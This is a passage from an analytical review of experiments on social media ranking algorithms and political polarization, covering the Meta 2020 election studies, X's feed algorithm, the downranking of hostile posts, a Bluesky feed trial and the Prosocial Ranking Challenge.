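Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a different problem, which a longer trial with the same design wouldn't solve. People on social media influence each other, so changing one person's feed is different from changing everyone's. In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message let users share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it, and another 280,000 through their friends. In the 2020 experiment, participants' friends mostly kept their ordinary feeds. The experiment therefore can't show whether pages would have responded to Facebook demoting like-minded sources for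 everyone by writing for a more mixed audience, or by finding new ways to reach their own supporters.

### The dispute over Meta's role

Meta paid for the project, and only Meta could run it. Michael Wagner, a professor whose role was to observe the collaboration independently, spent more than 500 hours doing so. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he stands by his verdict that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the researchers had "independence by permission". The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on methods and interpretation. But they never had the raw data on individual users, and Meta encouraged them to publish first the experiments that its own staff expected to show the smallest effects. (Those were also the quickest to analyse.)

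Meta also didn't let the academics design new kinds of changes to the platform. Demoting every post from one side is a blunt method, and a balancing layer that looked for posts from the other side that the user might value could have had a different effect.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside researchers as having "full operational and intellectual independence". Nyhan and colleagues say that they registered their analysis plan before the data became available and that Meta could not block the results.

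A more specific criticism is that Meta changed what the control group saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, which ran on the same dates as the demotion. The changes were meant to limit false claims about voter fraud, and the published study didn't mention them. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

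This is a bigger problem for the chronological feed experiment, which compared that feed directly with Meta's ranking, than for the demotion experiment. If the emergency changes affected both groups in the demotion experiment, the comparison between them is still fair. The like-minded share of the control group's feed also stayed stable throughout. But the changes may have removed some of the most inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, leaving fewer for the demotion to reduce than in a normal month.

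Critics have also objected to the use of Meta's own classifiers. Krause and colleagues wrote that such research gave companies control over the coding of variables. Two members of the project, González-Bailón and Lazer, rejected the charge in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* maintains that relying on a platform's classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that the unmentioned emergency changes raise doubts about the data.

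The demotion experiment used the same classifier to choose which posts to demote and to measure the change in exposure. Nyhan and colleagues disclosed that the classifier was internal to Facebook, and they compared its scores with users' own descriptions of their politics. The attitude results came from surveys and didn't depend on the classifier. But if it misclassified the politics of many sources, the real cut in exposure to like-minded sources was smaller than a third, and the null results are less informative.

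The project published another null result in 2026, when Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that cutting exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs. The experiment varied the reliability of sources, not their viewpoints. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the change was small because it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. He adds that the participants were volunteers and that Meta's emergency measures had already cleaned up the feed.

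### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided these disputes by running their experiment without the platform's involvement. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the engagement results and for the one significant effect on opinions.

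| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. If turning it off had reversed this, the right-hand column would show a fall of about 0.12.

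The difference may come from the accounts that people followed. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news outlets. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found.

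Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the null results on Facebook. It fits the demotion experiment fairly well, since participants kept their friends, pages and groups, and like-minded sources still supplied more than a third of their feeds. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

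The X experiment replaced one complete method of building a feed with another, and neither was designed for political variety, so it didn't test a balancing layer. Switching to the chronological feed removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and discards the ranking of the rest. The Facebook demotion kept the platform's ranking but lowered like-minded sources within it. This difference also affects engagement. Iyer reports that people given a chronological feed in 2020 spent dramatically less time on Facebook, whereas the demotion had no significant effect on time spent.

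## Moving hostile and extreme posts down on X and Bluesky

The Facebook experiment demoted all posts from like-minded sources, whatever their topic. Two experiments in 2024 were more selective. On X, researchers moved hostile political posts down people's feeds for a week, and people came to feel slightly warmer toward the other party. On Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, a feed that limited prolific and extreme posters showed people less toxic content, and people seem to have enjoyed it at least as much as a feed built for engagement.

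Both experiments changed the tone of the feed, and the Bluesky one also changed how much space a few very active people took up. Neither was designed to widen the range of viewpoints.

### Reordering a feed from the browser

The researchers ran the experiment without X's help, using a browser extension that sent each feed to their server for reordering. Participants installed the extension in Chrome or Edge on a computer.

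*Reranking Social Media Feeds* describes how the extension moves a post down without deleting it. The extension takes the post out of its original place, counts how many posts the user has scrolled past, and puts it back when the user reaches its new position. That position can be a fixed distance further down, such as 100 places, or it can depend on how harmful the post seems.

In the X experiment, a small classifier on the server picked out the political posts, using a broad definition that covered news, social issues and mentions of officials or activists. A GPT language model then scored only those posts for hostility, and the extension moved the hostile ones down. This added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. The control group had the same delay, since a slower feed alone might make people use X less.

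The study required a desktop browser, which ruled out many potential participants. On one of the two recruitment sites, 4,293 people started the screening, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others dropped out because they were on phones or unsupported browsers.

Moving posts up is harder than moving them down because the extension has access only to the posts X has already chosen. If X picks posts for engagement, they may include few calm posts from the other side to promote. The guide suggests workarounds such as writing new posts, collecting posts from a list of suitable accounts, or taking them from someone else's feed. Each has problems. For example, a post written by researchers needs working buttons and believable replies, and a post taken from another feed may make little sense outside its original conversation.

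### What counted as hostile

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, took their definition of hostility from earlier research on threats to democracy. It has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for political violence
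- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- a wish to keep away from people on the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

The language model gave each political post one point for each part it expressed, and the extension treated posts scoring four or more as hostile. For example, a post would score at least four if it said that the other party's voters are traitors, that their leaders should be jailed without trial, that nobody should make deals with them, and that decent people shouldn't be friends with them. A post that said only "no deals with them" would probably score one or two and stay where it was. A post that argued for stricter border controls without attacking anyone would score zero.

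At the start of the experiment, about 32% of the posts people saw were political, and a third of those were hostile by this definition. Hostile posts therefore made up roughly a tenth of the feed, or about 17 of the 158 posts the average participant saw each day.

The participants' feeds were unusually political because the researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Before that exclusion, the average feed was 17% political. The same layer would have had fewer posts to move for a typical X user.

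### Two degrees warmer

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, around the time of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. The first three days served only to record people's normal feeds and feelings. For the other seven, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds.

The study ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people finished. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own attitudes, taken from other participants' feeds. The table compares each treatment group with its control group. Feelings are measured on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

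| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using X | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while using X | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness while using X | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

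A 91% cut would reduce the number of hostile posts the average person sees from about 17 a day to one or two. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still see all the posts, but few people did, so in practice the layer worked much like a filter.

The rise in warmth is small, and its interval only just excludes zero. The result is more convincing because adding hostile posts moved feelings by about as much in the other direction, and because the researchers had specified the test in advance. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly.

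The change is small, at two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The team compares it to about three years of growing hostility between the parties in the United States, which makes it sound bigger than it is because surveys show that such trends move slowly.

A 91% cut and a 23% increase also had effects of about the same size, which is odd. The added posts may have had a stronger effect per post, since ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that they scored higher on the hostility scale than the posts the other group lost. Or the similarity may be a coincidence, since the intervals are wide enough for one true effect to be several times the other.

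Moving hostile posts down seems to have reduced anger and sadness only while people were using X. When the final survey asked how often they had felt these emotions over the past week, the groups didn't differ significantly. The change didn't make people calmer or more excited either.

### How this fits with the null result on Facebook

In the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025), co-author Martin Saveski contrasts the X experiment with earlier ones that demoted like-minded users or switched to a chronological feed. His team used language models to target the posts most likely to polarize people. This is a plausible reason for the different results, since few of the posts demoted on Facebook were political, let alone hostile.

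But the results may not differ much. If people's answers vary as much as assumed earlier, the Facebook experiment could rule out only changes of more than 4 degrees, so a change of 2 degrees would be within its margin of error.

The two studies also measured different things. Affective polarization depends on warmth toward both parties, but the main result on X covers only warmth toward the opposing party. The public data for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version of the study published in *Science* in 2025, include people's warmth toward their own party before the experiment but not after it, so they can't show whether the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties narrowed.

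The experiment also doesn't show that the effect lasts, since the final survey came the day after the re-ranking ended. Tiziano Piccardi, who co-led the study, wrote in December 2025 that the team planned to study long-term effects. A platform would keep such a layer running, so it would be more useful to know whether the effect grows, holds steady or wears off with continued use. A separate experiment on three platforms ran for six months.

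*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* did find a lasting change, though it used no layer. It describes two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 people, on the effects of following such accounts. Giving people an incentive to unfollow them improved feelings toward the other party by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. That percentage can't be compared directly with changes in degrees on a feeling thermometer, since a 23.5% improvement from 20 degrees, for example, is less than 5 degrees.

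The effect of unfollowing may last longer than that of a layer because it changes the list of accounts that any later feed draws on. A layer stops working when the user removes the extension, and the same accounts return to the top of the feed. New follows also lasted in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, where people who turned the algorithm off kept following the activists it had introduced them to.

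### Did people use X less?

The two versions of the paper report different results for engagement. The 2024 preprint, released before journal publication, reports no significant effect. Its figures for the experiment that moved hostile posts down are below.

| | Control group | Hostile posts moved down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% |
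| Share of posts reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% |

The share of posts that people liked was about a sixth lower in the treatment group, and the share they reposted was more than a third lower. These differences weren't statistically significant, mainly because people's behaviour varied so much, but they would be large enough to matter to a platform if they were real. The figures therefore don't really support Piccardi and colleagues' conclusion that any effect on engagement would be small.

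According to ScienceBlog's account of the *Science* version, people who had hostile posts moved down in their feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

The two versions' results differ partly because the preprint gives figures for sessions and rates, while the later findings include totals. Total likes can fall while the rate rises because people see fewer posts, as with like-minded posts in the Facebook demotion.

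This can't be the whole explanation. The preprint also found no significant change in time spent, and its rate of likes was lower in the treatment group, not higher. The statistical analysis must have changed too. The public data pair each person's behaviour during the experiment with their behaviour in the three days before, which helps a lot when some people use X far more than others (the average was 44 minutes a day, but the median only 19). Yet the preprint reports that its null results held up after adjusting for earlier behaviour, so that adjustment alone doesn't explain the change either.

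The published result is still the better guide, partly because it agrees with other evidence. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Hiding posts is a stronger measure than moving them down, but a layer that cuts exposure by 91% comes close to hiding them.

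Hostile posts may hold people's attention without earning more clicks. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A platform that judged the layer by likes per post could therefore miss its effect on time spent, which is closer to what advertisers pay for.

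Spending less time on X isn't necessarily a loss for users. Piccardi and colleagues report people's emotions but not how satisfied they were with their feeds, so it's unclear whether they left sooner because the feed was duller or because they had seen enough. In the unfollowing experiments, people said they were more satisfied with their feeds, and they engaged as much as before.

### A feed built from scratch on Bluesky

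Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds and collect all public posts, so Brady and colleagues (2026) didn't have to intercept anything for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. By default, users see a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, but they can choose among thousands of feeds written by outsiders.

The researchers built the entire recommender themselves, so their feeds weren't balancing layers on top of an existing one. They collected about 20 million posts over eight weeks and filtered out spam, bots, hate speech and sexual content. They labelled each remaining post for traits such as political leaning, toxicity and constructiveness. They then estimated which posts each participant was likely to engage with and ranked the posts.

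The order depended on which of three feeds a participant had drawn at random:

- The engagement feed imitated the ranking on platforms like X and Facebook.
- The chronological feed put the newest posts first and served as the control.
- The "diversified extremity" feed turned down people who post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The experiment had 2,000 participants, all Democrats or Republicans in the United States, and covered the weeks before and after the 2024 presidential election.

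A platform could apply the third feed's rules as a layer over its own recommender. The results might differ, because the layer would be choosing from different candidates. If the recommender had already filled the list with posts from the platform's most prolific users, ranking those posts lower would leave fewer alternatives than the researchers had.

### Less toxicity and a truer picture of other people

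The engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. These figures may understate the effect of a commercial feed, because the researchers had already filtered out hate speech.

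The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed did. It also gave them a more accurate idea of what other people find acceptable. In the surveys, participants rated how appropriate it was to post toxic political content, from −50 to 50, and guessed how other people on Bluesky would rate it. If the average rating is −40 but people guess −25, for example, they are underestimating how much others disapprove. The engagement feed made this kind of mistake worse, and the diversified feed reduced it.

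Such mistakes could matter because people who think everyone tolerates insults may be more willing to post them. But over the eight weeks, participants with the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more or less than those with the other feeds.

A feed with very little hostility may also give people a poor sense of how angry their fellow citizens are. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. An engagement-based feed showed so much moralized, emotional political content that people overestimated how normal it was to post it. A bridging feed, which favours posts that people on both sides are expected to value, showed less of this content, but people then underestimated how normal some of it was.

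After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The enjoyment scale covered whether people liked using Bluesky each day, found the experience positive, looked forward to it and intended to keep using it after the study.

This is encouraging but tentative, because enjoyment was one of nine exploratory outcomes and the reported advantage appeared only after the election. The comparison was also with the researchers' own imitation of an engagement feed, which is easier to beat on enjoyment than one that a large company has refined for years.

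The study's rules make its engagement results hard to apply elsewhere. Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Someone who found their feed boring couldn't just stop visiting, which is the response a platform would worry about most. Participants on X were also told to use the site daily, but they could choose how long to stay, and they spent less time there when hostile and extreme posts were moved down.

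### Which side's posts move down

The two experiments changed how hostile people's feeds were, and any effect on viewpoint diversity was a by-product.

Suppose a reader's feed has 30 political posts, 20 from their own side and 10 from the other. A layer then moves nine hostile posts too far down the feed for the reader to reach.

| | Own side's posts left | Other side's posts left | Other side's share |
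| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Eight of the nine came from the reader's own side | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| Eight of the nine came from the other side | 19 | 2 | 10% |

Moving the same number of hostile posts down could make a feed more balanced or almost completely one-sided, depending on which side wrote them. Someone who follows mostly like-minded accounts might see more attacks on the other side than on their own, so moving hostile posts down would make their feed more balanced. But a feed that picks posts for the replies they provoke might be full of the other side's most insulting posts, and moving those down would make it more one-sided.

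The daily exposure figures in the X team's public data cover the share of posts that were political, the share that were hostile and the average hostility score, but not which side the posts supported. The finding that Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly doesn't show this either, because it is about the readers and not the posts they stopped seeing.

Hostility can also overlap with viewpoint. Rejecting any compromise with the other party is a political position, and so is supporting a candidate who refuses to accept election results. Moving down only posts that meet at least four of the eight criteria protects most blunt opinions, but a movement with an antidemocratic programme would have many of its posts moved down. Many people would welcome that, but it still narrows the range of positions in the feed, and choosing the eight criteria is a political judgement.

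The Bluesky feed used scores for toxicity and constructiveness, which are judgements about content even if they don't favour a party. William Brady was therefore only partly right when he told Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that his team wasn't making top-down decisions about content. He said the aim was "representativeness", so that a few extreme users don't drown out everyone else. According to the same article, the algorithm didn't select a diverse range of political views.

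Limiting extreme posters can lower a feed's score for viewpoint diversity. If posts are scored from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), a feed with five posts at each end has an average distance of 1.11 between two posts. Replacing them with three posts at −0.5, four at 0 and three at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.47, even though the new feed has three positions instead of two and may be much closer to what most people think. A layer that rewarded distance, like the one on Blendle, would choose the feed with the two extremes.

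Bluesky is also a poor place to look for balance between left and right. Its users lean left, so even a feed that gave every user an equal voice would lean left. Such a feed might show a conservative participant many opposing views and a liberal participant hardly any.

The X experiment came closer to testing the effect of viewpoints when it showed one group extra hostile posts. Those posts matched participants' own attitudes, so their feeds became both more like-minded and more hostile, and they felt colder toward the other party. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers would have needed another group that got calm posts from its own side. A group that got calm posts from the other side would have tested viewpoint diversity itself. The method allows this, and the team's guide lists adding posts from the other party as a possible use.

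Calmer feeds might still help indirectly if feeling a little warmer toward opponents makes people more willing to read their posts, but a two-degree change seems too small to expect much of this effect. Researchers could use the extension to test it by recording whether people open and like more of the other side's posts after a week with fewer insults.

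## Five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months

In 2024, Stray and colleagues ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which offered $60,000 in prizes for better ways to rank social media posts. They then tested five rankers on 9,386 people in the United States around that year's presidential election. Two reordered posts by tone, and three added posts from outside the user's feed. The challenge came closer to testing what happens when people see calm posts from the other side, which the researchers who moved hostile posts down on X didn't test.

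Taken together, the rankers slightly reduced affective polarization. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

As in the earlier X experiment, a browser extension changed the feeds, but this time on all three platforms at once. It randomly assigned two sevenths of participants to a control group and one seventh to each ranker. Everyone kept their ordinary feeds for at least the first two weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's later answers and behaviour with their earlier ones. Participants filled in surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in January 2025.

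### What makes a post "bridging"

Three of the rankers use bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that both sides will value. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, contrast it with engagement-based ranking, which shows people what similar users liked, regardless of what everyone else thought. Bridging aims to build mutual understanding and trust across divides without requiring people to agree. One sign of a bridging post is "diverse approval", meaning likes from people who usually disagree. A ranker can also use survey answers or the wording of the post.

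The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. X used to display a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. Since February 2022 it has used a model that predicts each rating as

constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The program estimates all of these from past ratings, without information about anyone's party. Suppose nine right-leaning people rate a note helpful (1) and one left-leaning person rates it unhelpful (0). That 90% approval would have passed the old rule's 84% threshold. In a simplified version of the new model, the constant is 0.5, leniency is zero, and the raters' positions are +1 on the right and −1 on the left. If the note's position is 0.5, the model predicts all ten ratings correctly with a helpfulness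 of zero, which is below the required 0.40. If all ten people had found the note helpful, their positions couldn't explain the ratings. The note's helpfulness would be 0.5, and X would display it.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. The raters' estimated positions became less divided into two camps, but the share of their interactions that was negative rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other changes on X could have contributed to these results.

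Choosing which notes to show is different from ranking posts in a feed. In June 2025, X began testing a way to identify posts liked by people who usually disagree, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). But Social Media Today reported that X said at the time the ratings wouldn't affect how many people saw a post.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested bridging in small artificial feeds in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). Nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments on political and social topics, and about 1,000 others then saw feeds made from those arguments (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, 2026). Bridging brought people's beliefs closer together on some topics but not others. People rated the feeds ranked by engagement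 favourably but formed more polarized and less accurate beliefs from them.

### Two rankers for tone and three for content

| Ranker | Reorders posts | Removes | Adds | What it varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Tone |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Tone |
| Diverse Approval | No | Political posts | Political posts that should appeal to both parties | Viewpoint |
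| Challenging Stereotypes | No | The most political 20% of posts | Posts that contradict party stereotypes | Viewpoint |
| Add News | No | Nothing | News, up to 15% of the feed | Source and viewpoint |

The two Uprank rankers use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to score posts and comments for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging sorts by the average of these scores. The other ranker subtracts from that average half of a score for manipulative language, such as fearmongering or stereotyping, and half of a score for toxicity.

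The subtraction can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a well-argued post that also insults the other party scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.3 for toxicity, while a friendly post about a local fair scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging ranks the argument first. With the subtraction, the argument's score falls to 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2, below the fair post's 0.3.

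These rankers moved the average post by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. Their classifiers had flaws, and Stray and colleagues dropped one meant to measure "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, later discussed the project's reliance on toxicity scores in a lecture on the project's difficulties.

Diverse Approval replaces posts about political or social issues, and adds more such posts if they make up less than 15% of the feed. The language model GPT-4o-mini predicts how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each possible replacement, and gives it a score from 1 to 5 for each. Both scores must be at least 3. The researchers didn't systematically check how accurate these predictions were.

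This ranker could narrow the range of opinions in a feed. Suppose an argument for stricter gun laws scores 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans, and an argument against them scores 2 and 5. Neither qualifies, but a post praising firefighters that scores 4 and 4 does, so the feed loses both sides of the gun debate. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found a similar problem in data on 70 million links shared on Facebook, reported in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*. A simple bridging rule could move links from better websites to the top but also push controversial topics down. They suggest taking topics into account if a feed is meant to keep covering all of them.

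Challenging Stereotypes looks for posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. It also uses people's survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agree with, and the reverse. It alternates between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts, but its filters exclude strongly partisan ones, so people don't see the full range of opinion.

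Add News draws on 95 outlets with high reliability ratings. A quarter of the posts it collects come from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It then picks the posts most similar to the recent content of each person's feed. This selection doesn't preserve the political balance, so someone whose feed leans one way could get a less balanced mix.

Nobody yet knows how much these three rankers widened the range of viewpoints that people saw or consumed. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reported what happened after the rankers changed people's feeds, but the team hadn't yet analysed the text of the 196 million items that the project recorded participants seeing.

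### A slightly smaller gap between the parties

The table gives each ranker's effects compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and active time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level before correcting for the number of tests.

| | Affective polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
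| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled result | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

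The polarization index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. This result is just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

About half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other. Neither change was significant on its own. Affective polarization can fall without people feeling much warmer toward the other party, so a study that reports only the gap between the two feelings doesn't show which one changed.

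Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States at the average rate of the past four decades. They also say the effect is similar to those found in earlier experiments, including the one that moved hostile posts down on X, though that experiment reported only warmth toward the other party. The announcement of the results contrasts them with the null findings from Facebook in 2020 and suggests that the algorithms probably explain the difference. But the results may not really differ, since an effect this small would also have been within the Facebook demotion study's margin of error.

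The researchers found no measurable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

There was also no sign that news knowledge improved, even among people who saw extra reliable news. In each survey, participants judged whether five headlines were true, two or three of which the researchers had altered. The estimate for Add News was slightly negative, at −0.089 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to +0.04. Five headlines are a rough test of what someone has learned from months of posts.

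### More time on X, less elsewhere

Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so a change of 0.3 minutes a day is large enough that a platform would care about it. These averages cover only desktop browsing and include people who didn't use a given platform. Relative to them, the pooled estimates amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X.

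Participants also differed widely in how much they used X. Among those with data on their use of X before the rankers started, half spent less than 13 seconds a day there. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the increase on X disappeared and total time on the three platforms fell significantly. The increase on X therefore came from a minority who used it more.

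The pooled time estimates may also describe only two of the five rankers. They match the supplement's estimates for the two Uprank rankers combined to within about 0.001 minutes on every platform. A simple average of all five effects on X would be +0.13 minutes, less than half the pooled +0.32.

The cause is probably the statistical model, which compares people only with others who have the same joining date and treatment start date. The researchers gave most of the control group a nominal start date of September 6, when the Uprank rankers began. The other three rankers began in October, so few people in the control group could be compared with their users. The pooled survey results come from a simpler model and are close to the average of all five rankers.

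According to the paper's subtitle, the rankers reduced polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Whether it fell overall also depends on the measure. The study's preregistration, a public plan filed before the rankers started (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*), gives the main measure as total time across all three platforms. By that measure, people spent 0.19 minutes less a day, a fall of about 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly 5% to a tiny gain.

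It would be fair to say that there was no large loss of engagement overall. The researchers are more careful in their conclusion than in the subtitle. They describe the effects on engagement as small and sometimes positive, and say that better algorithms need not conflict with a platform's business.

Total interactions, such as likes and shares, followed a similar pattern, falling by about 6% on Facebook and rising by about 20% on X, with no significant change overall. The researchers had also planned to report interactions per post seen, but a software fault made the early counts of posts seen on Facebook unreliable.

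### Time and experience moved apart

For the experience index, people reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The pooled index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, while time spent on X rose.

This suggests that time spent is a poor measure of satisfaction, but the two pooled figures alone don't prove it. The index covers all three platforms, so people might have enjoyed X more and Facebook less. The pooled time figure also comes mainly from the Uprank rankers, while most of the fall in experience came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

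The results for single rankers are better evidence. With Challenging Stereotypes, people spent about 12% more time on X and interacted with nearly 40% more posts, yet their overall experience index fell by 0.064. Judged only by usage of X, this ranker would have seemed a success. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%, but people's reported experience hardly changed.

Splitting participants by party shows a similar mismatch. Republicans, including independents who lean Republican, spent about 0.7 minutes less a day on the three platforms, a drop of roughly 8%, with no detectable change in their experience. Democrats spent about as much time as before but reported a worse experience. (These time estimates, too, probably reflect mainly the Uprank rankers.)

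Stray and colleagues suggest that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes made the experience worse because negative news puts people in a bad mood, posts that contradict their expectations can be unpleasant, and the rankers replaced political posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes but not Add News, which removed nothing. Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with posts from sources people hadn't chosen, but it had no measurable effect on experience. According to the announcement, the team hadn't tested and refined its rankers with users, as a company would before a launch.

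The wording of the index may also matter. Someone who read a reliable report about a war could say they had seen content that was bad for the world, even if they were glad to have read it, so the index does not quite measure whether people liked their feeds. But it also includes a question about useful information, and a feed with more reliable news might be expected to score well on that.

Two of the three rankers meant to broaden what people saw led users to report worse experiences. The third, Diverse Approval, may have avoided this by choosing posts that nobody would object to. Neither of the rankers that changed only tone measurably worsened reported experiences.

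### Could platforms do better on both counts?

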